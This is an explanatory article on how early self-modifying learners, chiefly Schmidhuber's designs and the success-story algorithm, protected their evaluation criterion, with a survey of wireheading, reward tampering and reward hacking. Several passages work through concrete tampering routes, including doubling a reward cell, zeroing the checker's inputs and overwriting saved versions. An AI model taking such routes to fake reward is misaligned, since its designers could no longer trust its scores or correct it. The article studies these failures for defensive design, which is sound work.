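# Keeping the evaluation criterion out of a self-modifying learner's reach: the designs of the 1990s and how far they hold

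## Self-modifying learners and the criterion that judges them

A self-modifying learner is a program that learns from experience and can also rewrite the procedure by which it learns, including versions it wrote itself. Many of the early designs, from 1987 onwards, came from the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Because most rewrites are useless or harmful, all of these designs needed an evaluation criterion for choosing which to keep. The design question is how to keep that criterion out of the learner's reach, and whether this still works once the learner can act on the world that contains the criterion.

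### A program that changes its own odds

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The *environment* is everything outside the learner that it acts on and receives input from. The *reward* is the number the environment gives the learner to show how well it has done. The *policy* is the modifiable part of the learner, which determines what it does next. A policy is *self-modifying* when it contains the instructions that change it.

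Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, describe a learner simple enough to follow by hand. In one experiment it has a row of fifty program cells, each holding seven probabilities, one for each possible instruction. A pointer moves along the row. At each stop, the learner draws an instruction at random according to the cell's probabilities, draws the instruction's arguments the same way from the next few cells, and executes the result. Four of the instructions (Add, Sub, Mul, Mov) do arithmetic or copying on seven numbered work cells. JumpHome sends the pointer back to the start. IncProb raises one probability by 15 percent and rescales that cell's seven values to sum to one. EndSelfMod affects when a test takes place. The table of probabilities is the policy, and IncProb is the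 only instruction that can change it.

At the start every instruction has a probability of one in seven, or 14.3 percent. If IncProb runs and its arguments point at the entry for Add in cell 12, the chance of drawing Add there rises to 16.1 percent, and the chance of drawing each of the other six instructions falls to 14.0 percent. Ten such increases to the same entry bring it to about 40 percent. But IncProb also has an entry in every cell, and the arguments can just as easily point at one of those, which makes the program more likely to modify itself. This happened in the experiment, where the frequency of IncProb rose steeply soon after the start and fell again towards the end, when there was little left to learn.

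In this experiment, the environment puts random numbers x, y and z into work cells 0, 1 and 2 and later checks work cell 6. The reward is 1 if the number there is within 0.0001 of the correct value of some function, and 0 otherwise. The functions get harder over time, from x + y up to (x + y − z)<sup>8</sup>. For the last one, Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would need about 10<sup>17</sup> trials on average.

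### Why the judge has to stay fixed

If a careless designer had kept the running total of reward in work cell 5, the instruction Add(5, 5, 5) would double it. With each choice having a probability of one in seven, that instruction comes up on average once in 2,401 draws, compared with 10<sup>17</sup> trials for the eighth power, and many other instructions would do nearly as well. Once the total was above zero, each doubling would count as a burst of reward. A rule that keeps whatever speeds up reward would therefore keep every change that made the doubling more likely, and the program would become very good at doubling cell 5.

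Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a general version of this. In their setup, rewards lie between 0 and 1. One action manipulates the measurement and always yields 1, while honest work yields at most r on average, with r below 1. A reward n steps ahead is multiplied by γ<sup>n</sup>, where γ is a discount factor below 1. Manipulating at every step is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the most any policy can achieve. One step of honest work, followed by the best possible future, is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). This is lower by at least 1 − r, which is positive for every γ, so making the agent more patient does not make honest work the better choice.

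The proof assumes that the manipulating action is available in every state and that honest work never earns full marks. If honest work could earn full marks, it might score as well as manipulation. If manipulation is unavailable, the result no longer holds, and this is the assumption a designer can remove, by leaving the action out of the learner's repertoire. The lemma also concerns only the *best* policy, which a weak learner may never find, although at one draw in 2,401 a learner would not need to be strong to find it.

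Schmidhuber had stated the general requirement some years earlier, in *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels* (1993). The paper describes a network that can read and alter all of its own connection weights, including the weights that do the altering. He writes that some things must still be hard-wired, because algorithms that lead to good evaluations must always win out over others: "We may not allow the system to change this basic rule of the game."

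### Five parts of the criterion

In a working system that one rule turns into five separate pieces of machinery, and the evaluation criterion is all of them together. (Schmidhuber and colleagues use the phrase more narrowly in 1997, for the condition that triggers a test.)

| Part | In the 1997 learner | What write access to it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Source of reward | The checker that compares work cell 6 with the correct value | Reward for any answer at all |
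| Record of reward and time | The running total of reward and the clock, with a copy of both stored at tests | Reward that never arrived, or slow progress that looks fast |
| Acceptance test | The success-story algorithm, which undoes self-modifications not followed by a lasting rise in reward per unit of time | A pass for every change |
| Saved earlier versions | A stack of old probabilities, copied just before each change | A bad change that nobody can undo |
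| Moment of testing | A countdown of rewards that begins after the learner's own EndSelfMod instruction | A test that never comes |

All five need protection. The acceptance test, for instance, only divides reward by time and compares the results, so a learner that could falsify the reward total could pass the test without changing it.

Only in the last row does the learner already influence the criterion. Schmidhuber and colleagues deliberately let the policy decide some of the timing of evaluation, because rewards can arrive long after the change that earned them and no fixed delay suits every environment.

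### Wireheading, tampering and hacking

A learner is usually said to be *wireheading* when it takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward. Africa and Ting trace the word to experiments published in 1954 by Olds and Milner, who implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current themselves. The rats did so compulsively, neglecting food and sleep. An animal normally gets the pleasant signal by doing something useful, such as eating, but the electrode supplied the signal without the activity.

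*Reward tampering* is a more exact term. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use it for inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. It has three kinds, according to what the agent gets at:

- Code. The agent changes the program that computes the reward, or that program's output. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use it to set its score directly.
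- Feedback. Designers often train a reward function on human judgements, or send it updates, and the agent can interfere with those. In one hypothetical case an agent receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own, with a reward function that is always at its maximum.
- Inputs. The agent leaves the reward function alone and corrupts the information that goes into it. The standard theoretical example is the "delusion box" of Ring and Orseau (2011), a device with which an agent distorts its own perceptions so that it appears to be doing well.

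*Reward hacking* is the broadest of the terms and covers scoring well by any route the designer did not intend. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, call it a generalization of wireheading. Their running example, an office-cleaning robot, may make messes in order to clean them if it earns reward for each mess it cleans up. The count of messes is accurate, but the reward function is a bad one. Everitt and colleagues exclude this kind of gaming from reward tampering. All reward tampering that raises the reward is therefore reward hacking, but much reward hacking involves no tampering.

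Writers define wireheading differently, though the disagreement is mostly verbal. Everitt and colleagues apply the word to interference with the reward program or its output, whereas Africa and Ting apply it to interference with the measurement, which can mean the inputs. Africa and Ting distinguish wireheading from a badly specified reward because the remedies differ: a bad specification has to be improved, while wireheading requires an architecture in which the agent cannot control its reward signal.

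### Rewriting the criterion and influencing what it measures

The central distinction in this subject is between *rewriting the criterion* and *influencing what the criterion measures*. A learner does the first when it changes one of the criterion's five parts, so that the same behaviour gets a different verdict. It does the second when it leaves those parts alone and changes the state of affairs they respond to.

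A designer can prevent the learner from rewriting the criterion from inside the program by giving it no instruction that writes to the storage holding the criterion. The designer cannot also remove all the learner's influence on the evaluation, because the learner needs some influence to earn reward honestly. The 1997 learner, for example, earns its reward by putting a number into work cell 6, which the checker then reads.

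The arrangement is safe in that experiment because the learner can do little to the checker except give it a number. But the cleaning robot, if rewarded for seeing no mess, can either mop the floor or cover its camera. Both actions change what the camera reports without changing the reward code, so a ban on writing to the reward program permits both. Tampering with inputs, and much tampering with feedback, happens through such actions in the world, which restrictions on the learner's instructions don't prevent.

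Amodei and colleagues describe a further difficulty, which they call environmental embedding. Some physical object, perhaps a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute the reward, although theorists treat reward as simply coming from the environment. An agent that can act broadly enough on the world can act on that object too. Their example is a board-game player that tampers with the sensor that counts the score. Such an agent can rewrite the criterion through ordinary action in its environment, even if its instruction set contains no instruction for doing so.

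Someone also has to draw the line between the two. Everitt and colleagues point out that a standard Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task, is not enough to determine whether an agent has tampered with its reward function. The model specifies states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. It does not specify which part of the world is the reward function, which parts the agent may change, or which conditions the designer was relying on. The line was easy to draw for a program on a 1990s workstation, because the designer had written the code and data for the reward total and the test separately from the policy.

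In the 1993 network, an assumption keeps the evaluation criterion out of the learner's reach. Special input units let the network observe its own errors, the differences between its outputs and the target values. Schmidhuber assumes that neither the inputs nor the targets depend on the network's earlier outputs through the environment. He needed this assumption to derive the learning rule, because it sets certain derivatives to zero. It also means that the network cannot change the standard it is judged by. Outside such a set-up, someone would have to ensure that it cannot.

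### The early systems

Four designs, or families of designs, make up the early history:

- 1987: Schmidhuber's diploma thesis in Munich, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning*. It proposed a hierarchy of program pools in which higher-level programs rewrite lower-level ones and earn reward from the lower level's performance. Its abstract, which Langdon reproduces in his bibliography of genetic programming, opens by denying that a small number of algorithms can capture the essence of learning. Schmidhuber (2017) lists the thesis as the first concrete case of recursive self-improvement.
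- 1993: the self-referential neural network, which puts all the levels of the hierarchy into a single set of weights.
- 1994–97: the incremental self-improvement learners, beginning with Schmidhuber (1994), in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, where reward goes by the name of "payoff". The fifty-cell learner belongs to this family.
- 2003: the Gödel machine, a design for an agent that can change any part of its own code, its reward function included.

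The papers of the 1990s deal with credit assignment, which means working out which earlier change deserves credit for a later reward. They do not discuss tampering. The fixed component of the 1994 learner is called the "unmodifiable top-level credit assignment strategy", and Schmidhuber criticized his own 1987 work for lacking a convincing strategy of this kind. He worried that a worthless change might happen to come just before a period of high reward, or that a valuable one might take a long time to increase reward. Of his twenty comments on the 1994 design, one deals with self-modifications that are useful only by chance, and none deals with a learner that tampers with its own reward.

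That reading came later. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem of an agent tampering with its reward function, but they are referring to his Gödel machine. Its reward function was part of the code that the agent could rewrite, so the design had to give the agent a reason not to change it.

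## Choosing which parts the learner may write

Unlike the Gödel machine, which could rewrite everything, including its reward function, each of Schmidhuber's designs of the 1990s let the learner's own operations change only storage locations he had chosen in advance. He kept the criterion outside those locations. How much protection this gives depends on details that are easy to overlook, such as where the checker stores its copy of the question.

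### A network that can change all its weights

The self-referential weight matrix of 1993 seems at first to let the learner write everything. It is a recurrent neural network, in which the activations of the units at one time step help determine the activations at the next through connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Normally the programmer's training procedure adjusts the weights. In *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, Schmidhuber gives the network its own means of reading and changing them.

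He does it by numbering the connections. Take a network with 10 input units and 30 other units. Every unit has a connection to each of the 30 non-input units, which makes 40 × 30 = 1,200 weights, and eleven binary digits are enough to give each one an address. Eleven of the non-input units spell out the address of a weight to read, and a special input unit then takes on that weight's value. Eleven more, the modifying units, spell out the address of a weight to change, and one further unit, Δ, gives the size of the change:

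w<sub>ij</sub>(t + 1) = w<sub>ij</sub>(t) + Δ(t) · g(‖adr(w<sub>ij</sub>) − mod(t)‖²)

The double bars denote the distance between the weight's address and the address on the modifying units. The function g is 1 when that distance is zero and nearly zero otherwise, so the network changes one weight at a time. The weights that lead into Δ and the modifying units also have addresses, so the network can change how it changes itself.

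The score comes from comparing outputs with target values. Each output unit k has a matching input unit, eval<sub>k</sub>, which shows the latest error:

eval<sub>k</sub>(t + 1) = d<sub>k</sub>(t) − o<sub>k</sub>(t)

Here d is the target and o the output, and eval is 0 at steps that have no target. The objective, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is half the sum of the squared errors over all outputs and all time steps:

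E<sup>total</sup> = Σ<sub>t</sub> ½ Σ<sub>k</sub> eval<sub>k</sub>(t + 1)²

After each training sequence an outer procedure, which the network cannot alter, moves every initial weight a little in the direction that lowers the total:

w<sub>ab</sub>(1) ← w<sub>ab</sub>(1) − η · ∂E<sup>total</sup>/∂w<sub>ab</sub>(1)

The constant η sets the size of the step. *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight Change* (Schmidhuber, 1993) defines the usefulness of a set of weights strictly by evaluations from the environment.

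The network needs to receive these evaluations as input because, as Schmidhuber (2020) points out in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, a network that has no access to its own errors cannot learn a better way of using them. But the eval units are input units, and connections end only at non-input units, so the network could not write to the eval units even with complete control over its 1,200 weights.

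The network can ignore its eval units, but it gains nothing by doing so. Suppose the target is 0.8 and the output 0.3. The eval unit shows 0.5, and the error adds ½ × 0.5² = 0.125 to the objective. If the network sets every weight leading out of that eval unit to zero, nothing inside it responds to the error any more, but 0.8 − 0.3 is still 0.5 and the objective still grows by 0.125. The derivation of the learning rule shows this in general form. The derivative of eval<sub>k</sub>(t + 1) with respect to any initial weight is minus the derivative of o<sub>k</sub>(t), so a weight affects the score only by affecting the output. By ignoring its eval units, the network also loses information it could have used to do better later in the sequence.

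A small change to the wiring would spoil this. Suppose the designer had computed the score from an ordinary unit u that receives the error through a single weight v, so that u = v · eval and the objective is ½u². The score is the same as before when v is 1, but it is perfect when v is 0, whatever the outputs are. The network could set v to 0 with one write. Even if it didn't, the outer procedure would push v towards 0, because the derivative of ½v²·eval² with respect to v is v·eval², so with a small step size every correction shrinks v as long as any error remains.

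The network's write access is also limited in time. Its changes to its own weights last only until the end of the training sequence, when the procedure discards the final weights. Only the initial weights carry over to the next sequence, and only the outer procedure writes those. Schmidhuber considered this a weakness. As a simple alternative, he suggested testing the final weights against the best set so far and keeping them if they did better. The network could then write its own starting point, subject to that test.

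Schmidhuber called the network a thought experiment and reported no trials of it, so the case for its safety rests on the equations and on the assumption that outputs do not influence later inputs or targets. The number of operations per time step grows as n² log n, where n is the number of connections, and is roughly 15 million for the 1,200-weight example.

### The instruction language of 1995

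The instruction set of the 1995 incremental self-improvement learner limits which parts of storage the learner may write to. The storage is one array of numbered cells, which ran from −1,000 to 100 in the experiments. Ordinary instructions may write only to the lower part, the work area. The upper part holds the program cells, each with its own table of probabilities, as in the fifty-cell learner of 1997.

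An instruction can refer to any cell in the array. Its arguments take only as many values as there are instructions, 19 in one experiment, but each argument normally points to a register, a work cell that holds the actual address. Registers can hold numbers up to 10,000, so the learner can easily produce an address in the program area. The interpreter, the fixed routine that executes the instructions, checks the address first. If an instruction would write outside the work area, the interpreter skips it and goes back to the first program cell, but instructions may read any cell.

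Schmidhuber notes that the instructions are universal, meaning that the learner can combine them to write any computable sequence of integers onto the work area, within the limits of the hardware. This universality does not extend where the learner can write. In principle, the learner could build a working copy of its judge in the work area and feed the copy an enormous reward total, but the real judge would still use the real total.

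Only two instructions, IncP and DecP, can change the probabilities. IncP takes a number c between 1 and 99 and shrinks the gap between a probability and 1 to c percent of its size. With 19 equally likely instructions, each starts at 1/19, or 5.3 percent. An IncP with c = 50 cuts the gap from 94.7 to 47.4 percent, raising the chosen probability to 52.6 percent. Each of the other eighteen falls to 2.6 percent. DecP does the reverse. A third instruction, GetP, multiplies a probability by 10,000, rounds it and copies it into a work cell, where the learner can do arithmetic on it. A probability of 5.3 percent appears there as 526.

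Even here, no probability may fall below a small constant, MinP, which was 0.001 in the experiments. An IncP or DecP that would break this rule has no effect. If all the probabilities start equal, an IncP with c = 2 is just allowed, raising one instruction to 98.1 percent and leaving each of the others at 0.105 percent. With c = 1 the others would drop to 0.053 percent, below MinP, so the IncP would be ignored. The learner can therefore make an instruction very rare but can't remove it. In particular, it can't freeze its policy for good by removing IncP and DecP.

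The probability floor makes long programs less reliable. With 19 instructions, no choice can be more than 98.2 percent likely, so a program that depends on twenty correct draws in a row succeeds at most about 70 percent of the time. Schmidhuber attributed part of the gap between his learner's best and average performance to this remaining randomness.

The learner did use its access to the instructions that control self-modification. At one point in the run described below, 167 saved changes were in force. Five had altered the probability of IncP in a single program cell, and eight had altered, in various cells, the probability of EndSelfMod, the instruction that ends a self-modification and lets testing resume.

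Before IncP or DecP takes effect, the system saves the old probabilities on a stack, a pile of records from which it can remove only the top one. Each record also holds the time, the total reward so far and the address of the program cell. The learner thus causes writes to the stack but doesn't choose what they contain. The bottom record, with time 0 and reward 0, cannot be removed. It sets a fixed baseline for the oldest surviving change, which is measured against the learner's average reward since the start of its life. The top-level strategy restores old probabilities when reward per unit of time has not risen enough. The learner cannot modify this strategy, because no instruction writes to it. This restriction applies only to the learner, and the system's designer allows that a human teacher might step in and stop the strategy from undoing changes that the teacher considers valuable.

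A learner that can cause writes to the stack can have some power over it even without choosing what is written. The stack had room for 10,000 records and never came near to filling up. For longer runs, Schmidhuber proposed a circular stack that overwrites its oldest records when it is full. A learner that made more than 10,000 changes within a single self-modification would then overwrite every earlier saved version before any test took place. Schmidhuber does not discuss this, and only an unusual learner would do it, but the number is not out of range. In the first million time steps of one experiment, the learner made 36,729 changes to its probabilities.

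| Part of the 1995 system | Can the learner read it? | Can the learner write it? |
|---|---|---|
| Registers and other ordinary work cells | Yes | Yes |
| Input cells, including the displayed reward | Yes | Yes, until the environment writes there again |
| Contents of program cells | Yes | No; the interpreter fills them with the instructions drawn |
| Instruction probabilities | Yes, with GetP | Only with IncP and DecP, and never below MinP |
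| Saved versions on the stack | Only the height of the stack | It can cause a new record but not choose the contents |
| Bottom record of the stack | No | No |
| Clock | Only a copy, as a remainder after division by 10,000 | Apparently not |
| Reward total used for judging | No; at most the latest reward | Apparently not |
| MinP, the interpreter and the top-level strategy | No | No |

The input cells in the second row have negative addresses, so they lie inside the work area, where Add, Mov and the other ordinary instructions may write. In one of Schmidhuber's two tasks, the environment contains thirty variables, numbered 0 to 29. Every 1,000 time steps it counts how many hold a value equal to their own number, gives that count as reward, writes it to an input cell, and resets the variables to zero. The address rules would let the learner write 10,000 into that cell.

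The learner would apparently gain nothing by writing to the input cell that holds its reward. The top-level strategy uses a separate total, R(t), the sum of all the rewards the environment has provided, and none of the instructions writes to it. Schmidhuber does not discuss the case, so this is an inference from the address ranges. He also does not say whether his code added each reward to R(t) directly or read it from the input cell. If the code read the cell after the learner had had a chance to write there, the learner could have changed R(t).

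The results suggest that the learner could not forge rewards by overwriting the cell that displayed them. Over the run's million rewards, a perfect learner could have earned 30 million. This one earned 18.7 million, and was averaging 23.7 per reward by the end. A forged reward could have been worth up to 10,000, so a few thousand of them could have pushed the total past the honest maximum. The learner had probably overwritten the cell many times by accident, because after ten million time steps almost every cell in the work area held an integer quite different from its starting value.

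The display is only a copy, which is the safe feature of this design. If a learner corrupts it, any of the learner's later instructions that read the cell will get a wrong value, so the learner is in much the same position as the 1993 network that disconnects its eval units.

### A checker that reads the learner's cells

In the thirty-variable task, the environment resets every variable to zero, which is already the correct value for variable 0. When Schmidhuber switched off IncP and DecP, the learner averaged 1.41 per reward, and he attributed about 1.0 of that to variable 0 being correct from the start. That amount was too small to matter, but a similar coincidence with zero could have ruined the function task of 1997.

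In that task the learner finds x, y and z in work cells 0, 1 and 2 and leaves its answer, the value of one of five functions, in cell 6. It may write to all seven work cells. Suppose a programmer, to save three variables, had the checker calculate the correct value from whatever cells 0, 1 and 2 contained at the time of the check. The instruction Sub(a, b, c) subtracts cell b from cell a and writes the result into cell c. The learner could then run four subtractions:

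- Sub(0, 0, 0)
- Sub(1, 1, 1)
- Sub(2, 2, 2)
- Sub(6, 6, 6)

All four cells now hold zero. The checker therefore gets 0 for x + y, for x + y − z, and for the square, fourth power and eighth power of x + y − z. The answer in cell 6 is also 0, so the learner passes every task without calculating anything.

An even shorter program would work for the four harder functions. Add(0, 1, 2) replaces z with x + y, which makes x + y − z equal to zero, and Sub(6, 6, 6) produces the matching answer. Each instruction requires four choices, each with a one-in-seven chance of being the right one. When all choices are equally likely, the pair therefore comes up in either order about once in 2.9 million attempts. That is far more often than a program that actually computes the eighth power.

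Neither program changes the checker's code, the reward total or the acceptance test, and both write only to cells that the designer gave the learner. The mistake is that the checker reads part of its standard from those cells. A designer can look for such mistakes by listing every value that the evaluator reads and marking the ones that the learner can write. In the function task, only the answer in cell 6 should be marked.

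The real checker seems to have kept its own copies of x, y and z. Schmidhuber and colleagues state the condition for success in terms of the numbers that the environment generated, without mentioning the cells. Better evidence is the program the learner arrived at, which subtracts y from z, subtracts the result from x, squares three times and jumps back to the start, and writes only to cell 6. If the checker had read the cells, a two-instruction shortcut would have been available, and over about 100 million trials the learner would very probably have settled on it.

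### Credit that the learner can move but not make

In the 1995 language, the learner cannot write to the reward total. Eight years earlier, Schmidhuber had tried letting the learner assign credit itself, under a rule it could not break. The keywords of *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning* (Schmidhuber, 1987) include "bucket brigade" and "EURISKO", two earlier approaches that help to show what such a rule is for.

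The computer scientist John Holland's bucket brigade algorithm runs a small economy inside the learner. Many simple agents bid for the right to act. The highest bidder pays the current holder, acts, and then sells the right to the next bidder. The environment pays the agents that complete the task. Mutated agents with some starting money replace those that go bankrupt. An agent's wealth is therefore the system's record of how useful it has been. But Holland's scheme has no conservation law, so money can arise out of nothing. This would be a serious weakness in a learner that can create and rewire its own agents, because an agent that found a way to generate money would be indistinguishable from one that had been useful.

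The thesis closed it. Its learners, which Schmidhuber named PSALMs (prototypical self-referential associating learning mechanisms), also consist of competing agents. These agents have actions for creating and connecting other agents and for assigning credit to them. The system can pass credit around but cannot create any, because only reward from the environment may add to the total and only consumption may reduce it.

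Suppose three agents hold 10 units each. If one gives 5 units to another, they hold 5, 15 and 10, and the sum is still 30. No internal action can raise that sum as long as the rule holds and the learner cannot rewrite the routine that enforces it. This prevents inflation, the equivalent of a learner doubling its own reward total.

Conserving the total credit does not ensure that it goes to the agents that deserve it. An agent that can assign credit might send it to its own copies, or to agents that return it, and the sum would still be 30. Forbidding the learner to write to the record, as in 1995, also prevents this, but then the learner cannot improve how credit is shared out, which the fixed top-level strategy decides.

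### Eurisko: scores among the data

Eurisko had neither protection. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that looks for new concepts and new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide the search. It stores everything as *units*, records with named slots. One slot, Worth, holds a number from 0 to 1,000 that rates the unit's value. Another, MyCreator, holds the name of the person who typed the unit in or of the heuristic that produced it. According to the journalist George Johnson, every MyCreator slot held Lenat's name when Eurisko began its experiments, and a growing number later held the names of heuristics.

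Heuristics are units too, and they work by examining and modifying units. The program's records of merit and authorship are therefore part of the data that its rules rewrite. That data also includes the main control loop, which selects a task, carries it out and reviews the outcome. Lenat originally represented the loop this way so that Eurisko could improve its own control code. He reports that the attempts always ended in bugs, which he attributes partly to the program's limited knowledge of programming and learning.

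Lenat did much of the judging himself, outside the program. After every 12 hours or so of machine time, he went through the results, threw out heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded the ones he understood and liked. The best-known application took 1,300 hours, or roughly a hundred reviews. He split the credit for the result 60 to 40 between himself and the program and wrote that neither could have won alone. No heuristic could change the criterion he applied, but such reviews take a lot of a person's time and work only as long as that person can tell a good rule from a bad one. In 1995, Schmidhuber complained that Eurisko and every other earlier approach he knew of either left many essential parts unmodifiable or lacked a convincing overall strategy for assigning credit.

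Lenat applied Eurisko to a national tournament in a science-fiction war game, in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships within a fixed budget. He entered the rules by hand as 146 new units, and Eurisko simulated battles between fleets to find out which designs won. This is the function task's problem on a larger scale, because Eurisko's copy of the rules was stored among the data it could modify. If Eurisko had weakened a rule in that copy, it could have produced fleets that were unbeatable in simulation but illegal or useless at the tournament, where the organizers decided the result using their own printed rulebooks.

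Eurisko won in 1981 with a fleet that experienced players found absurd. Most of its 96 ships were slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Eurisko had found loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 people on board, still enough to run the ship. The organizers rewrote the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with a different fleet.

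## Writing the test that keeps or undoes a self-modification

Lenat could review Eurisko's new rules twice a day and throw out the bad ones. The 1995 learner changed its own probabilities tens of thousands of times in roughly its first 45 seconds of computing, so its designer needed a rule that a program could apply unaided. In *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies*, Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph (1997) asked how to force a self-modifying policy that acts partly at random to trigger better and better self-modifications. Their answer was the success-story algorithm (SSA), in which the agent stays ready throughout its life to undo any earlier self-modification if reward per unit of time has not increased since then (Schmidhuber, 2011, *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*).

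Whether rewards have increased depends on how far back the comparison goes. When rewards are noisy, the last ten trials may be too few to be informative, while the last ten thousand may include a long period when the learner was much worse. SSA measures from the times of earlier tests rather than over a fixed window, and it uses only the tests whose subsequent changes are still in place.

### The procedure

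The system keeps a stack with two kinds of entry: old parts of the policy, and *tags*. A tag is a pair of numbers, the time of a test and the total reward up to that time. With R(t) for the total reward from birth to time t, the 1997 version runs as follows:

1. Whenever the learner is about to change part of its policy, the system copies the old part onto the top of the stack.
2. When a test begins, the system reads the current time t and the total R(t). If the stack holds no tag, the system adds the tag (t, R(t)), and the test is over.
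3. Otherwise it takes the topmost tag, (t′, R(t′)), and the next one down, (t″, R(t″)). If there is no second tag, it uses the learner's birth, when time and reward were both 0.
4. It checks whether reward has come faster since t′ than since t″:

   (R(t) − R(t′)) / (t − t′) > (R(t) − R(t″)) / (t − t″)

If so, it adds the tag (t, R(t)), and the test ends.
5. If not, it removes every saved part above the tag for t′ from the stack, newest first, and restores each to the policy. It then removes that tag and returns to step 2.

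All the changes made between two neighbouring tags therefore stand or fall together.

Suppose the stack holds the tags (100, 10), (200, 30) and (300, 60), and the next test comes at time 400, when the total is 65. The learner did well until time 300 but has earned only 5 since.

| Topmost tag | Reward per step since that tag | Reward per step since the tag below | What SSA does |
|---|---|---|---|
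| Time 300 | 5/100 = 0.05 | 35/200 = 0.175 | Undoes the changes made after 300 |
| Time 200 | 35/200 = 0.175 | 55/300 = 0.183 | Undoes the changes made between 200 and 300 |
| Time 100 | 55/300 = 0.183 | 65/400 = 0.1625 | Keeps the changes made between 100 and 200, and adds the tag (400, 65) |

SSA has undone everything the learner changed after time 200. The changes made between 100 and 200 stay. Any changes from before time 100 also stay, because no tag lies beneath them and the procedure as printed never reaches them. The 1995 version doesn't have this gap, since each saved part has its own time and reward total.

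The test is harsh in the second row, where the learner earned 0.3 per step between 200 and 300, its best rate ever, and its reward fell only after 300. SSA still undoes the changes from that good stretch in the same call, without first letting the learner run for a while with only the latest changes undone. With six more units of reward, for a total of 71, SSA would have kept the earlier changes, because the rate since 200 would have been 0.205, just above the 0.203 since 100. The low reward after 300 may have been a delayed effect of something changed before then, but SSA cannot determine whether it was.

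### A chain of rising rates

Let t<sub>1</sub>, t<sub>2</sub>, …, t<sub>V</sub> be the times of the tags that survive a test at time t, from the bottom of the stack to the top, leaving out the new tag. The test guarantees the following chain, which Schmidhuber and colleagues call the success-story criterion:

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t<sub>1</sub>))/(t − t<sub>1</sub>) < (R(t) − R(t<sub>2</sub>))/(t − t<sub>2</sub>) < … < (R(t) − R(t<sub>V</sub>))/(t − t<sub>V</sub>)

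In words, the average reward rate since each surviving tag is higher than the rate since any tag below it. In the worked example, only one earlier tag survives, and the chain is 0.1625 < 0.183.

A stack of a hundred tags would give a hundred inequalities, and every rate in them changes as time passes. SSA still compares only the top two tags. This works because the reward rate since the earlier tag is a weighted average of the rate between the two tags and the rate since the later one, so the later tag has the higher rate exactly when reward has come faster since that tag than it did between the two.

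In the example, the stretches up to time 300 have rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and their order can't change because they are in the past. A new test adds one stretch at the end, here with a rate of 0.05, so only the comparison with its neighbour can fail. When SSA removes the tag at 300, it merges the last two stretches into one with a rate of 0.175, which is still below 0.2. Merging again gives 0.183, which is above 0.1. One successful comparison is enough because the earlier stretches were already in rising order.

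The 1995 learner tested itself after almost every instruction, so usually only its most recent self-modification could have just failed. Schmidhuber still needed to repeat the test in a loop, because the reward rate counts all time spent acting, learning, testing and undoing. Restoring old probabilities takes time, and if no reward arrives during it, undoing one change can lower the reward rate measured since the change before it enough for that one to fail too.

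### What the test takes for granted

SSA has a single observation of each change, the average reward per unit of time since the learner made it. The learner lives only once, so it cannot run the same stretch again with the old policy. SSA therefore assumes that changes that have survived every test so far will remain useful, at least until the next test. Schmidhuber and colleagues state this assumption openly. It is weaker than what most reinforcement learning methods of the time needed, because it does not require the learner's current input to contain everything relevant about its situation.

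The test does not prove that a particular change caused an increase in reward. Schmidhuber concedes that the system will never have such proof, and adds that one cannot even rule out being punished tomorrow for having scratched one's ear ten years ago. A change also gets credit for all the reward that follows it, including reward due to much later changes. Schmidhuber intended this, because a self-modification that makes the learner better at finding further self-modifications may bring in no reward by itself, and a test that measured only its immediate effect would undo it.

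If the task becomes harder, reward drops, and SSA can't distinguish this drop from one caused by a bad change. It then undoes changes, newest first, until it reaches a policy that passes again. Schmidhuber argues that a learner with no other information can't do better, since the drop might just as well be a late result of its own actions. In an environment where reward keeps falling whatever the learner does, SSA eventually undoes everything it can. The chain then holds only trivially, as it would for a learner that never changed anything. Schmidhuber and colleagues also don't guarantee that the learner will find the best policy or improve at any particular rate.

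SSA can undo a bad change to the learner's probabilities, but not the effects that change has already had on the environment. If the change led the learner to use up a resource or lock itself in a room, restoring the old probabilities won't replace the resource or unlock the door. Schmidhuber hoped that a learner would develop its own ways of repairing such effects, which would survive the test if they increased its reward.

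### Lucky and harmful changes

A useless or mildly harmful change can pass the test if it happens to come before a period of higher reward. Suppose a learner has earned 0.2 per step for 1,000 steps. It then makes a change that lowers its true rate to 0.18, but by luck it earns 0.22 per step over the next 100 steps, so the change survives. At time 1,100 it makes a good change that doubles its true rate from 0.18 to 0.36. At time 2,100 the rates since birth, since 1,000 and since 1,100 are 0.277, 0.347 and 0.36. Because each rate is higher than the one before, SSA keeps both changes. Without the harmful change the learner would be earning 0.4 per step, but SSA does not make that comparison.

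Schmidhuber raised this objection himself and gave three replies. First, any learner without complete knowledge of its environment has to judge by experience, so SSA shares this risk with all inductive learners. Second, a harmful change usually survives because later changes have more than made up for it, so the result isn't catastrophic. Third, the learner can always reverse an old change by making a new one.

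The last part is the best of the three. In the example, a reversal would raise the rate from 0.36 to 0.4, so the test would favour it, but the learner would first have to find it by chance. The second part describes how a harmful change can go unnoticed. It gives reassurance that the total keeps rising, but it doesn't help a designer tell whether a given surviving change is any good.

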